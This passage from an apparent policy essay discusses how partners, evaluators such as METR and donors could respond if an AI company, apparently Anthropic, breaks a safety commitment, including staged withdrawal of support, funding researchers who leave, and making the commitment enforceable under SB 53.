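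Partners can withdraw their support in stages. Anyone who endorsed the broken commitment should withdraw the endorsement immediately, because the measure they praised no longer exists. Campaigners can continue to support a good bill, but should stop citing the company as a model of good behaviour. Testers should probably leave last. In the earlier example, they had a 5 per cent chance of changing a decision. If the breach lowered that to 3 per cent, it would still be above the break-even chance of 2.5 per cent, and the public would need their reports more.

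A threat to leave also needs funding, because researchers who quit may lose shares and will need somewhere to work. Paying 50 of them for a year, at an assumed $500,000 each, would cost $25 million, about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving has spent on advanced AI since January 2024. Donors could promise this in advance, which would make the threat more believable even if nobody used the money.

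Evaluators have a different problem, because a company can replace them. If METR left Anthropic in protest and a consulting firm that does other business with Anthropic took over, Anthropic could still advertise its outside inspections. Evaluators would need to agree on minimum terms and agree not to replace a colleague who left because those terms were breached. Several of them have made a start with an open letter that sets out standards of independence.

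Partners can also ask that a broken promise have consequences besides their leaving. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its safety framework or face a fine, and Anthropic could write the 14-day wait into that framework. The fine might be small for a company its size, but the state would have grounds to investigate a breach, and Anthropic would no longer be the only judge of whether it had kept its promise. Amodei has described the company's voluntary measures as "steps which we hope to formalize over time", and Anthropic could formalise this one without waiting for Congress or its rivals.
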